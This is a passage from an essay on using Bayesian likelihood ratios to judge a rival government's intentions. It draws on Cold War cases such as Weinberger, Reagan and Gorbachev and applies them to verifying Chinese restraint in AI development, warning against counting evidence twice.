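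Vansittart's case is weaker evidence for comparing messages than it looks, because Yarhi-Milo also notes that he distrusted Germany from the beginning. Much the same distrust led Caspar Weinberger, Ronald Reagan's defence secretary, to misjudge the Soviet Union. In 1990 he still maintained that neither the treaty eliminating medium-range missiles nor the withdrawal from Afghanistan meant that Moscow had given up its aggressive designs.

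Reagan and his secretary of state, George Shultz, changed their minds about Soviet aims partly because of what Gorbachev told a home audience. In 1988 Gorbachev proposed competitive elections, secret ballots and term limits to a Communist Party conference. Many of the officials in the audience stood to lose power, which made the proposals hard to dismiss as a show for foreigners. Reagan had also come to like Gorbachev over four summits, and it's difficult to say how much each of these mattered. American intelligence analysts, who paid more attention to Soviet forces, did not change their view until mid-1989.

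These people used different inputs in the calculation. Weinberger apparently thought a hostile Soviet Union was about as likely to sign the treaty as a friendly one, so his likelihood ratio was about 1. His arithmetic was sound, and he could have been right about the ratio. But an observer who chooses the ratio after seeing the evidence makes an error, because then no evidence can count against the observer's view. An American who says today that an order capping Chinese training runs would be convincing, and says after Beijing issues one that any racing government would have done so, has not tested anything. Writing down the two probabilities beforehand makes this harder.

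Similar habits could lead presidents and intelligence analysts to overlook a Chinese ministry's instructions on AI to provincial officials. Governments also misjudge each other's domestic politics. Putnam found that negotiators at Bonn usually did, and most American officials did not realise what Schmidt was doing, even though West Germany was an ally with a free press. American officials are unlikely to be better at judging whether a Chinese leader is hiding a concession from party critics.

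### Adding what the government does

A government's actions are usually stronger evidence of its intentions than its statements, so an observer's estimate should include both. The observer can multiply the likelihood ratios of two pieces of evidence if they are independent, meaning that among governments with the same intentions, those that show one are no more likely than the rest to show the other.

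Suppose the observer starts at 20% and finds a match, with a likelihood ratio of 2. The rival then opens its chip records to foreign inspectors, which the observer thinks is five times as likely if the rival intends restraint as if it doesn't. Multiplying the ratios gives 10, and the estimate rises to 71%.

That estimate would be too high if the matching home text was the order to open the records. A government that has issued such an order will probably carry it out whatever its intentions, because officials will act on it. The observer should therefore use the probability of inspections given that the order exists. If that is 90% for a government that intends restraint and 60% for one that doesn't, the second ratio is only 1.5. Multiplying the two ratios gives 3, and the estimate falls by 28 points to 43% because the order is no longer counted twice.

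Several matching texts can cause the same mistake. Three independent matches would have a combined likelihood ratio of 8 and raise the estimate from 20% to 67%. But if a ministry, a newspaper and a vice premier all repeat a sentence from one of Xi's speeches, they count as only one match.

An observer can also count evidence twice if the starting estimate already reflects it. For example, an observer might choose 20% because China trains fewer large models than the United States, and later cite the same fact as evidence of restraint. That fact is weak evidence anyway, since a chip shortage could explain it. The observer should write down what went into the 20%, including the promise made abroad, and then adjust the estimate only for new evidence.

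Yarhi-Milo found a circular version of this in American estimates of the Soviet Union. Analysts used assumptions about Soviet intentions to estimate Soviet military capabilities, then used those estimates to infer Soviet intentions. An analyst today could assume that China is racing, conclude that it must have hidden data centres, and then cite them as evidence that it is racing. Data centres should count as evidence only if somebody has found them by a method that does not depend on the assumption.

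Opinions can return to their source in the same way. Stansfield Turner, who ran the CIA under Carter, recalled that when he briefed the president, he had to allow that Carter might understand the Soviet leader better, having met him. If the agency had included Carter's impression in its estimate, he would have received his own opinion back as apparent confirmation. After a summit on AI, analysts should find out whether an official's confidence in Xi comes from a separate source or from the president's account of the meeting.

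It helps to assess conduct first and then ask what matching domestic and international messages add. If inspectors can see every large training run, a match adds very little, and a gap may only mean that the leader is protecting a deal from critics. If nobody can see the training runs, the messages matter more, but they are also easier to fake, because a government that isn't afraid of exposure can promise anything. The observer can still look for conduct that is hard to hide, such as a delayed product, a cancelled power contract or engineers leaving for other work. Each of these could have an ordinary commercial cause, so it may also be weak evidence.
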